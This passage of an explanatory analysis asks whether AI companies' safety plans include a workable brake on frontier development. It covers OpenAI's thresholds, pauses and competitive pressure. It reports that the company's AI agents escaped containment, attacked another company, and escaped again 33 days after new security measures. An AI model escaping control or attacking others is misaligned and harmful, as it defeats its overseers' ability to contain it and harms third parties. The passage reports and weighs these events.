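Progress at the national level was slower. Lehane wrote in September that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged it to act before adjourning. Until it did, OpenAI would support state laws, which it hoped would add up to a national standard that Congress could adopt. OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent organisations that assess AI risks. It had previously declined to support some of them, and Lehane said the recent jump in AI's abilities had changed the company's mind. Independent assessors could eventually help verify a pause, but they can't require one unless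 a law or an agreement sets when it should begin.

### Do the plans have a brake?

On the favourable reading, the companies believe their own forecasts, and their plans work. OpenAI restricted Astra before the model had harmed anyone, because of a threshold it had written down more than a year earlier. It later stopped its best models altogether, at what it called "a real competitive cost". It also published data that made its own restrictions look less effective than outsiders might have assumed.

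There is better evidence for the part about the plans than for the part about the forecasts. A company whose agents had just attacked another company would have good reason to stop and fix its security even if it expected no automated researcher for 20 years. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is stronger evidence of what its signatories believe, because it is specifically about automated AI development. OpenAI's decision to employ someone to lead its preparations for recursive self-improvement is stronger evidence of its beliefs for the same reason.

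苏 reported that some critics suspected OpenAI of proposing a shared threshold to buy itself time, and that others complained it was still too secretive and should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pachocki, defending OpenAI, wrote that publishing the perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that publishing the scores had a real downside for OpenAI and thanked the company for doing it anyway. Lehane responded to the related worry that safety rules protect large companies by saying that the rules should exempt start-ups, and that public standards would reduce the power of companies that now write their own.

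A shared limit would give OpenAI time to catch up if it was behind and protect its lead if it was ahead, so critics could call the proposal self-serving in either case. That makes the suspicion about its motives hard to test. A better test is whether the company accepts terms it doesn't control, such as a threshold measured by outsiders.

On the less favourable reading, the plans lack a way to slow the work that would withstand competition. OpenAI's two broadest stops came after its agents had escaped. The security measures it announced on 18 August did not prevent another escape 33 days later. It moved its computing power to other models and kept its March 2028 date. Axios described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

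The pauses so far don't settle this, because they set the companies back much less than the pause the plans might eventually require. In September, OpenAI had a specific gap in its network and a good idea of how to close it. Nobody has a similar fix for Pachocki's concerns about alignment and monitoring, or knows how long it would take to find one. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for 11 days and keep most of its lead. But if it has to stop for a year, a rival working at the same pace will catch up after three months and finish the year nine months ahead. Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's proposed thresholds are meant to make rivals pause too, but the companies have not yet agreed on what would start a pause or who could end it.
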